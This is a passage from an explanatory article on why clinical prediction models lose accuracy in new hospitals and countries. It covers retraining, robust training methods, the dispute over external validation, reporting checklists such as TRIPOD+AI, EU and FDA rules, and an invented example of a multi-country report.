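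Yang and colleagues also tried to fill in the predictors that the Vietnamese hospitals didn't record by matching each Vietnamese patient with similar British patients and combining the British patients' values. The unchanged model's AUC rose only to 0.590 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.522 in Hanoi, and after retraining the gain was not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, since the borrowed values add no information about the Vietnamese patient beyond the 14 measurements used for matching.

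LIRIC, a liver cancer model, shows what retraining can do with far more data. It estimates the three-year risk of hepatocellular carcinoma, the main form of liver cancer, from 46 items in routine health records. *Your Clinical AI Works in the U.S*, a post by TriNetX, the company whose network supplied the records, summarises the results published in *JHEP Reports*. The American data came from 64 healthcare organisations and included 46,679 cases and about 1.1 million controls. The other data came from 29 organisations in Brazil, Colombia, Georgia, India and Taiwan and included 5,992 cases and about 1.1 million controls.

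| Training | Test patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| American records | United States | 0.93 |
| American records | Five other countries | 0.84 |
| American model, retrained on records from the five countries | Five other countries | 0.92 |
| Records from the five countries only | Five other countries | 0.94 |

The drop from 0.93 to 0.84 means the model ranked 16% of pairs in the wrong order, up from 7%. Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss, but the American weights apparently didn't help, since a model built without them did at least as well. With nearly 6,000 local cases to train on, the American data may have had little to add.

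Only the AUC of 0.84 measures performance in new countries. The retrained models learned from the same five countries that supplied their test patients, so 0.92 and 0.94 are internal results, and a hospital in a sixth country should not expect them. All three figures pool the five countries, so they can't show whether a model will work in São Paulo, which is the question in the post's title. TriNetX reports good calibration for the American model in the United States but gives only AUCs for the other countries.

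TriNetX has a commercial interest in the conclusion that international data make retraining possible. Steve Kundrot, its chief operating officer, wrote the post and co-authored *LIRIC predicts Hepatocellular Carcinoma risk in the diverse U.S. population* with Jia, Gu and colleagues. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and reporting the drop in performance abroad does little to promote the model.

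### Training for hospitals that supply no data

Many hospitals can't retrain a model, so developers also look for training methods that make models more robust from the start. The simplest is to pool data from several sites. In *ARMD-Predict*, models trained only at Stanford transferred unevenly. For example, the AUC for vancomycin resistance in inpatients' urine samples fell from 0.838 at Stanford to 0.738 at a hospital system in North Carolina. The researchers could not measure how much pooling helped, because they tested the Stanford models on all of another hospital's cultures but the pooled models on only some of them.

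Developers can include the hospital's name as a predictor in a pooled model. As described earlier, this made almost no difference to the AUCs within hospitals, and a new hospital's name would not be among those the model was trained on, so the released antibiotic models leave it out.

Pooling favours the hospitals with the most patients. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) instead trains for the worst-performing hospital, by repeatedly measuring the error at each one and giving more weight to patients from the hospital where it is highest. Suppose one version of a model has errors of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60 at three hospitals, and another has an error of 0.45 at all three. With equal numbers of patients at each hospital, ordinary training would favour the first version, which has the lower average error (0.40), while GroupDRO would favour the second, which has the lower maximum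 error.

GroupDRO did slightly worse than plain pooling for the antibiotic models, with a median AUC of 0.711 against 0.720 at Mass General Brigham. That hospital system had supplied training data for both, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for a new hospital. GroupDRO also had little room to improve on pooling, because the pooled models performed similarly at all four systems, with median AUCs between 0.69 and 0.72. It can even reduce performance if one hospital's patients are harder to predict, since giving them extra weight can't remove unavoidable error.

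A more ambitious approach removes site signals from the model. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a network on health records from three hospital systems to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and deterioration within 48 hours. At the same time, they trained a second network to identify the hospital from the first network's internal features, and penalized the first whenever the second succeeded. They added another penalty when the best weights for turning those features into a prediction differed between hospitals.

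Adding both penalties raised the network's AUC at a fourth hospital system from 0.819 to 0.842 and lowered its expected calibration error from 0.055 to 0.039. With only one penalty, the AUC was 0.831 or 0.834, depending on which one was used. The penalties did not lower the AUC at the training hospitals, where it was 0.867 with them and 0.865 without. They also reduced how often a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the network's features, from 72.1% to 39.7% of the time.

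These gains come from one held-out hospital system, and Zhang and Li give no confidence intervals, so a gain of 0.023 could partly be chance. Their reasoning also depends on the assumption that a hospital's way of working affects the records but not the outcome. This is doubtful for readmission, which depends on when a hospital discharges people and whether it has a bed for them later. If the features contained no information about the hospital, the average predicted risk would be the same everywhere, which would be wrong for at least one of two hospitals with death rates of 5% and 15%.

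Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, changed the weight of each patient instead. Their models predict whether bowel cancer will return within five years of surgery to remove liver metastases. Their six cohorts came from the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, France and Austria. Among patients who had surgery alone, the share alive without recurrence after five years ranged from 22% to 62% across cohorts.

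One reweighting method sorts each training cohort into eight bands of predicted risk and uses a published meta-analysis to estimate how many patients would fall into each band in a broader population. If a band holds 10% of the training patients but 20% of the broader population, each patient in it counts double. Average calibration in the other cohorts improved for 3 of the 5 training cohorts treated with surgery alone and 4 of the 5 that also had chemotherapy. The gain ranged from about 5% to more than 50% and was largest where the unweighted model had been worst. The ranking of patients hardly changed. The method adjusts a model toward an average population, so it helps a hospital only if the hospital's patients are closer to that average than the training cohort was.

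### Choosing the model that fits the hospital

A hospital may also be able to choose among several published models. Bertsimas and colleagues propose picking the one whose training cohort had the outcome rate closest to the hospital's own. They trained a model on each cohort, tested it on the others and measured the average gap between predicted and observed risk. For each of the five surgery-only cohorts, the model from the cohort with the closest five-year outcome rate had the smallest or second-smallest gap.

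The differences between models were large. A model from Johns Hopkins, where 78% of surgery-only patients had a recurrence or died within five years, had an average error below 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where outcomes were similarly poor. In Graz, where only 38% did, the error was nearly 35 points. Testing the model only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, which are on different continents, would have suggested that it generalised well.

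Outcome rates at Johns Hopkins and Graz differ by 40 points, so most of the 35-point error probably came from the difference in average risk, which a new intercept could correct. To apply the choice rule, a hospital must know its own five-year outcome rate, which it could also use to correct the intercept of any of the models. Bertsimas and colleagues prefer choosing to recalibrating because recalibration on the target patients may mix model selection with evaluation. That is a problem only if the hospital uses the same patients for both. Their own test has a similar weakness, because they calculated each target cohort's outcome rate from the same patients they used to test the models.

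A good match doesn't guarantee a useful model. The model trained in Graz was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, where outcomes were similar, but it gave nearly everyone a risk between 20% and 45%. Using it to decide who should get chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone.

### The dispute over external validation

If so many models need adapting, testing them at another hospital may seem pointless. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that every hospital should validate a model locally before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where doctors will use the model. A few good results then lead buyers to assume that the model works everywhere.

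Their strongest argument concerns models that depend on how a hospital operates. A model that predicts readmission uses information about discharge habits and record-keeping as well as illness. They write that if it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial warning system for severe infections. After criticism of its performance at individual hospitals, the developer announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

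Youssef and colleagues suggest testing the model first on the hospital's past records, then in "silent mode", where staff record its predictions without showing them to doctors and later compare them with what happened. The hospital can use these data to tune the model. Repeating the test catches changes in patients and care. Only a local test can show what the hospital's staff do with a prediction.

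One reason to keep external validation is that it helps hospitals choose a model. A hospital can't run every product on the market in silent mode, and tests at many other sites show which ones are worth trying. They also show how much a model's performance varies, which no single hospital can learn from its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues start from the same observation, that no model is ever permanently validated, but conclude that researchers should study this variation across places and times. The example of Johns Hopkins, Rotterdam and Graz supports both sides, because two external tests would have been misleading and only a wider range of cohorts revealed the problem.

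Local validation is also hardest for hospitals with little data. A hospital that tests 300 patients a year, 10% of whom have the disease, would need nearly five years to collect 140 cases. If it checked the model every year with 30 cases, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so a serious decline could go unnoticed. Validating prognostic models takes longer still, because the outcomes take years to observe: three for a silent test of LIRIC and five for a test of the liver metastasis models. Past records would shorten the wait, but many hospitals in poorer countries have few digital ones. Yang and colleagues also cite unreliable power and internet connections and a shortage of trained staff, and warn that AI projects may divert money from more basic needs.

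Evidence from other hospitals can make a small local sample more useful. Suppose tests at many sites showed that a model needed no intercept correction on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between sites. A small hospital then estimates a correction of −0.69 from 30 patients, with a standard error of 0.48. The partial pooling formula from the previous section gives the hospital's own estimate a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.23), or 0.52. The correction becomes −0.36, which lowers the predicted odds by 30% instead of 50%. The hospital could not do this calculation without the external tests, because it would have no good estimate of the standard deviation between sites.

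Youssef and colleagues are right that one or two external tests can't justify adopting a model, but local testing alone would leave small hospitals to choose a model with almost no evidence. A hospital can better choose which model to try from external tests at many sites, then use a local test to decide whether to rely on it.

### Testing the adaptation procedure

A hospital that retrains a model no longer uses the model that earlier studies tested. The American liver cancer model's AUC of 0.84 abroad says little about a version retrained in Colombia, and the Colombian version's results would say little about one retrained in Kenya. What the hospitals have in common is the procedure, meaning the original model together with fixed steps for adapting it to a given number of local patients. Researchers can test that procedure with a variant of leave-one-country-out validation:

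1. Leave out one country and train the model on the others.
2. Sort the left-out country's patients by date and set aside the most recent ones for testing.
3. Adapt the model with the earliest 100 of the remaining patients, then separately with the earliest 300 and the earliest 1,000.
4. Test the unchanged model and each adapted version on the patients set aside.
5. Repeat for every country.

The results show a hospital in a new country how much improvement to expect from adapting the model on 100, 300 or 1,000 of its own patients, and how much that improvement varies. They also show when a smaller change to the model is safer. For example, retraining many weights on 100 patients may well do worse than correcting the intercept.

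A model shouldn't be tested on the same patients used to adapt it. In the worked example, the corrected model predicts 66 cases among the 300 patients and doctors found 66, but the totals would match even if the model had assigned its risks at random. Among the next 300 similar patients, chance could put the ratio of observed to expected cases between about 0.75 and 1.3. The bias from reusing patients is usually small for the AUC, which an intercept correction doesn't change, and large when a hospital retrains thousands of weights.

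Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by using separate patients for retraining, setting the threshold and testing. If the correction is light, a hospital that can't spare 60% of its patients for testing can use the bootstrap instead, as long as it repeats the correction in every bootstrap sample.

Each retraining requires new test patients. A hospital can get them by testing the current version on each new batch of patients before adding that batch to the training data. The score then always measures the version that was in use. This works best while the model is in silent mode. Once doctors act on its predictions, successful treatment prevents some of the predicted events, and a model retrained on those patients may learn that they were never at high risk.

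## Reporting rules, and how far studies and approved devices follow them

A hospital that wants to buy or adapt a foreign model has to start from what the developers published, and a pooled AUC alone doesn't show how well the model did in any one country. Expert groups have drawn up checklists of what studies should report, and regulators have begun to write rules about the data behind medical AI, but neither guarantees that a hospital will see results for each country.

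### Checklists for studies

TRIPOD+AI, the checklist used earlier to assess the Kaggle datasets, is the main one for prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 items that they consider essential for any study that develops or tests a model, whether it is a logistic regression or a neural network. Debray and colleagues wrote a companion, TRIPOD-Cluster, for data that come from several "clusters", such as hospitals, studies or countries. These are the items that matter most for countries and subgroups:

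| Subject | Wording | What authors still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | "the number and location of centres" (TRIPOD+AI, 6a) | How to describe each country's health system |
| Patients | characteristics "overall and, where applicable, for each data source or setting" (TRIPOD+AI, 20b) | Whether each country counts as a setting |
| Splits | "whether the data were partitioned" (TRIPOD+AI, 12a) | Whether to split by patient, hospital or country |
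| Test and training data | "any differences between the development and evaluation data" (TRIPOD+AI, 16) | How to measure the differences |
| Subgroups | performance "including for any key subgroups" (TRIPOD+AI, 23a) | Which subgroups are key |
| Variation | "If examined, report results of any heterogeneity in model performance across clusters" (TRIPOD+AI, 23b) | Whether to examine it |
| Each cluster | performance "overall and for each cluster" (TRIPOD-Cluster, 13a) | What counts as a cluster |
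| Limits | next steps "with a specific view to applicability and generalisability" (TRIPOD+AI, 27c) | How far to extend the claim |

Because item 23b applies only "if examined", a team can comply without checking whether performance differs between countries. Suppose a team tests a model on patients from four countries and publishes only a pooled AUC with a confidence interval. If it never calculated the results for each country, it has complied with 23b. It has also complied with 23a if it doesn't consider country a key subgroup. TRIPOD-Cluster would require it to publish an AUC for each country as well.

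Collins and colleagues refer authors to TRIPOD-Cluster if their analysis accounted for clusters. If it did not, for example because nobody recorded which hospital each patient came from, Debray and colleagues advise authors to say so and use the general checklist. The stricter TRIPOD-Cluster checklist therefore applies mainly to teams that have already looked at the differences between clusters.

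Even TRIPOD-Cluster does not guarantee results by country. The schizophrenia trials described earlier were all international, so a separate result for each trial would satisfy item 13a without showing how the model performed in any one country. Under the checklist, though, authors should report any comparison of clusters that led them to drop one during development, which would reveal that they had removed a country after seeing its score. They should also report the performance of any recalibrated or otherwise updated model in each cluster.

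Many readers see only a paper's abstract, and TRIPOD+AI has a separate list of 13 items for abstracts. Authors should describe the setting and give performance estimates with confidence intervals, but no item covers variation between clusters or whether the test countries also supplied training data. An abstract could therefore comply while giving a single AUC for "patients from eight countries". The abstract of the anaemia study described earlier, for instance, left out the study's lowest result in a held-out country.

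Neither checklist sets rules for how to run a study. A team that splits its data at random by scan, so that the same patients appear in the training and test sets, has reported its study properly if it says so clearly, even though its results would be far too optimistic.

Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, go further on groups that are missing from the data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to their 29 recommendations, known as STANDING Together, of which 18 are for dataset creators and 11 for dataset users. Creators should describe where the data came from, including the location and, for health care data, how the health system is funded and who can access it. They should also name any groups they know to be missing.

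Developers who use a dataset should decide in advance which groups might get worse results from the model. They should then report performance for each group next to the overall figure, with a measure of uncertainty, and explain any group for which they had no data. Alderman and colleagues define groups broadly enough to include nationality and diagnosis, so a country or a disease subtype could qualify. Developers should also search for groups they didn't anticipate, and report any recalibration or separate threshold they applied to particular groups.

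Developers still choose the groups, and there is no minimum number of patients. Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to "prompt proactive inquiry rather than acting as a checklist". A developer could follow all of them and publish a sensitivity for one country based on 4 detections in 10 cases, with a confidence interval from 12% to 74%. Publishing that result is better than leaving the country out, because a hospital there can see how weak the evidence is.

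Reporting checklists are not meant for judging a study's quality, so Collins and colleagues refer readers to a separate tool for that, PROBAST+AI. It has 18 questions about testing a model, such as whether researchers assessed the outcome in the same way for all participants and whether they avoided leakage when they split the data. None is about whether performance varied between countries.

PROBAST+AI rates risk of bias separately from applicability, which is how well a study's patients, predictors and outcome match the assessor's intended use. Reviewers in Norway and Kenya could agree that a study of Norwegian patients has a low risk of bias, while only the reviewer in Kenya has serious concerns about applicability. A "low risk of bias" rating in a systematic review therefore does not show that a model will work in the reader's country.

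*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) provides another checklist, for studies that compare a program's diagnoses with a reference diagnosis. An example would be a test of software that marks X-rays as "fracture" or "no fracture". TRIPOD+AI suits models that give each patient a risk, and many studies evaluate both diagnoses and risks.

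### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act has a binding rule about geography. The Act classes most AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk, although the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may not be. The Act's data rules are in Article 10, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text in force since 27 July 2026.

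Under paragraph 3, the data for training, tuning and testing must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors" for the system's intended purpose. Under paragraph 4, the data must take into account the features of "the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Manufacturers must also examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and for gaps that prevent compliance.

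A manufacturer that sells a device in all 27 member states but has data only from Germany and Italy has to consider whether patients, equipment and care in Romania or Portugal differ in ways that matter. But paragraph 4 applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", and Article 10 doesn't require test data from every country, testing on a held-out country, a minimum number of patients or a particular level of performance.

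Datasets can also meet the standard in combination, so on a literal reading a manufacturer could train on data from ten countries, test on data from one, and argue that the data as a whole are representative. But varied training data do not replace testing. Article 10 also does not require the manufacturer to publish results by country. The European Commission's summary on the same page, which is labelled as not legally binding, is stricter than the law because it calls for data that are "representative, and free of errors" without the law's qualifications.

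These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. According to Cooley, another law firm, the start date for AI built into regulated products has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 made this change, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Industry associations had asked for medical devices to follow only the EU's device regulations, but Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise kept both sets of rules. A manufacturer planning to launch a device after the summer of 2028 may need to start collecting data from more countries well before then.

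In the United States, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers test on data that represent the intended patients and report results for relevant subgroups. FDA guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers can meet the law in other ways. In 2021, American, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine-learning practice, which the International Medical Device Regulators Forum revised in 2025. Under these principles, the data should also represent the intended patients, and test sets should be independent of training sets. These principles aren't binding either.

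Alderman and colleagues explain that manufacturers seeking authorisation for a device must usually specify its intended population and should provide evidence that it is safe for that population. A claim as broad as "adults with chest pain" covers patients from many kinds of hospital, so the evidence should be equally broad.

### What authors and manufacturers report

Studies often fall short of the checklists. Collins and colleagues cite more than a dozen reviews that found key details missing from papers on prediction models. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a 2021 review of cancer models, concluded that reporting needed to improve. Small samples are also common. Debray and colleagues cite a review in which 79% of published validations of covid-19 models included fewer than 100 patients with the outcome. Most of those studies therefore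 could not have estimated calibration precisely, even across all their patients. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system that reviewers can use to measure whether reporting improves.

The multi-country studies described earlier vary just as much in what they report. The anaemia study gave a confidence interval for each algorithm in each held-out country, while the paper on removing hospital signals from health records gave none.

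For medical devices, the best evidence comes from the summaries the FDA publishes. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) examined all 903 AI-enabled devices that the agency had listed by the end of August 2024. The summaries described a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that no such study had been done for 218 (24.1%), and did not specify whether one had been done for the remaining 180.

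| Reported in the public summary | Devices | Share of the 505 with a study | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 183 | 36% | 20% |
| Specificity | 176 | 35% | 19% |
| AUC | 82 | 16% | 9% |
| Data by sex | 145 | 29% | 16% |
| Data by age group | 117 | 23% | 13% |
| Prospective study | 41 | 8% | 5% |
| Randomised study | 12 | 2% | 1% |

The last column is more relevant to a buyer, who may be considering any of the 903 devices. For four out of five, the public summary doesn't even give the sensitivity. An earlier review of 692 FDA approvals found that 3.6% reported patients' race or ethnicity. In an August 2026 count, 2.5% of 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial.

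Manufacturers may have run tests and given the FDA results that the public summaries leave out, and sensitivity means little for some devices, such as software that only sharpens an image. But a hospital in another country usually can't see the confidential file, so it can't use unpublished results as evidence. The 218 devices whose summaries reported no performance study show that the FDA does not always require one. A company can obtain clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

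The table covers age and sex rather than countries, but the range of countries in the underlying data is probably narrow too. Alderman and colleagues note that most health datasets come from a small number of countries.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026) followed the same 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half of those within 458 days of authorisation. At any given time after authorisation, devices with missing information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as devices with published studies.

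The evidence for that is weak. The 95% interval around 1.39 runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a recall rate anywhere from 16% lower to more than three times as high. With only 43 recalls, the study could not have been much more precise. Recalls are also a poor measure of how well a model generalises, since some of them concern labelling or overheating. A model that misses a rare tumour type in one country may never prompt a recall if nobody there notices the pattern.

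### A specimen report

The following invented example shows what a multi-country report could look like. A model predicts the risk of a disease with common, uncommon and rare forms. The developers trained it on patients from countries A, B and C and set aside 4,500 other patients from the same hospitals for testing. They opened the records from country D only after locking the model and fixing the threshold for flagging a patient. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

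| Test patients | Country held out | Patients | Cases | AUC | Cases flagged | Observed/expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 2,000 | 200 | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) | 180, or 90% (85–94%) | 200/196 = 1.02 |
| B | no | 1,500 | 150 | 0.90 (0.87–0.93) | 132, or 88% (82–93%) | 150/155 = 0.97 |
| C | no | 1,000 | 150 | 0.88 (0.84–0.92) | 129, or 86% (79–91%) | 150/143 = 1.05 |
| A–C, common form | no | 4,380 | 380 | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 350, or 92% (89–95%) | n/a |
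| A–C, uncommon form | no | 4,100 | 100 | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) | 80, or 80% (71–87%) | n/a |
| A–C, rare form | no | 4,020 | 20 | 0.72 (0.59–0.85) | 11, or 55% (32–77%) | n/a |
| D | **yes** | 1,200 | 240 | 0.84 (0.81–0.87) | 192, or 80% (74–85%) | 240/160 = 1.50 |
| D, common form | **yes** | 1,110 | 150 | 0.87 (0.83–0.91) | 132, or 88% (82–93%) | n/a |
| D, uncommon form | **yes** | 1,045 | 85 | 0.80 (0.74–0.86) | 58, or 68% (57–78%) | n/a |
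| D, rare form | **yes** | 965 | 5 | too few to estimate | 2 of 5, too few to estimate | n/a |

Each row for a form of the disease compares patients who have that form with the same group of people without the disease, so the patient counts overlap. These rows have no calibration value because the model predicts whether a person has any form of the disease, and people without the disease can't be assigned to a form. The AUCs for A–C are averages of three AUCs, one for each country, so a site shortcut can't inflate them. A full paper would also report specificity, the calibration slope and a calibration plot for each country.

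These rows help explain why sensitivity fell from 88% in A–C (441 of 500) to 80% in D. The uncommon form, which is harder to detect, makes up 35% of the cases in D, compared with 20% in A–C. If the model had found each form as often in D as in A–C, it would have flagged about 209 of D's 240 cases, or 87%, so the mix of forms explains only about one of the eight percentage points. The last column suggests another cause. The model predicted 160 cases in D, but there were 240, so its risk estimates were too low and more patients with the disease fell below the fixed threshold.

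The developers could fairly summarise the table like this:

> In one country that supplied no training data, the model ranked patients well (AUC 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.87). At the planned threshold it found 80% of cases, compared with 88% in the training countries. Its predicted risks added up to only two thirds of the cases that occurred, so the model needs recalibration and a local test before use there. There were too few cases of the rare form to assess how well the model detects it.

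This version goes too far:

> The model, validated in 5,700 patients from four countries, detects 86% of cases and generalises across populations and disease subtypes.

Both numbers are correct, but three of the four countries had supplied training data, so only 1,200 of the 5,700 patients came from a new country. The pooled 86% is higher than the result in D, the only new country. The claim about subtypes contradicts the table, since the model missed 9 of the 20 cases of the rare form even in the training countries.

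Excessive caution can mislead as well:

> Because the model was tested in only one external country, no conclusion about its performance outside the training data is possible.

The 240 cases in D are enough to show that the model ranks patients there far better than chance and that the risks it predicts are too low. A hospital in D can act on both findings. A single held-out country can't show how much performance varies between new countries, so the developers can't give a prediction interval for a hospital in a fifth country. To learn more about this variation, they could hold out A, B and C in turn and add the results as separate rows, labeled as coming from retrained models.

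### Cost and privacy

Most of this detail takes little work to report. Developers already have each patient's predicted risk, diagnosis and country, so they can calculate results by country in minutes. Labelling the forms of the disease takes longer. If a pathologist needs ten minutes per case, the 740 cases in the specimen would take about 123 hours, although many hospitals already record the form as part of the diagnosis. Collecting enough patients for every row would take far more work, but honest reporting doesn't require it, since researchers can write "too few to estimate" in a row. Both TRIPOD checklists allow details to go in supplementary files, so lack of journal space isn't an obstacle.

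Privacy is a more serious objection. Alderman and colleagues warn that data on rare characteristics can identify people, particularly if someone can link several datasets, and that in some countries disclosing a person's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. Where individual records would put people at risk, they recommend publishing totals for each group instead.

The specimen table contains only totals. Someone who knows that a neighbour in D has the rare form would learn that the model missed three of the five people there with that form, but not whether the neighbour was one of the three. The privacy risk grows as authors combine more characteristics. A row for women aged 80 to 89 with the rare form at one named hospital might describe a single patient, and could reveal her diagnosis to anyone who knows that she took part. Authors can limit the risk by publishing countries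 and subtypes together but age and sex in separate tables.

Deleting a small count from a table doesn't hide it if readers can work it out from the totals and the remaining rows. Suppose a privacy rule forbids publishing counts below ten, and researchers blank out the row for the rare form in D. Readers can still calculate the number of cases as 240 − 150 − 85 = 5, and the number flagged as 192 − 132 − 58 = 2. The researchers would have to hide a second row as well, or merge the uncommon and rare forms into one row with 60 of 90 cases flagged (67%).

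Because merging can hide poor results on the rare form, a note under the table could state that the merged row includes fewer than ten cases of that form and that performance on it in D is unknown. The research team could also give the full counts in confidence to a regulator or to a hospital considering the model.

Leaving out small groups can harm the patients the privacy rule protects. If the developers deleted every row for the rare form, doctors in all four countries would have no warning that the model missed nearly half of those cases in A–C, and might send such patients home because their predicted risk was low.
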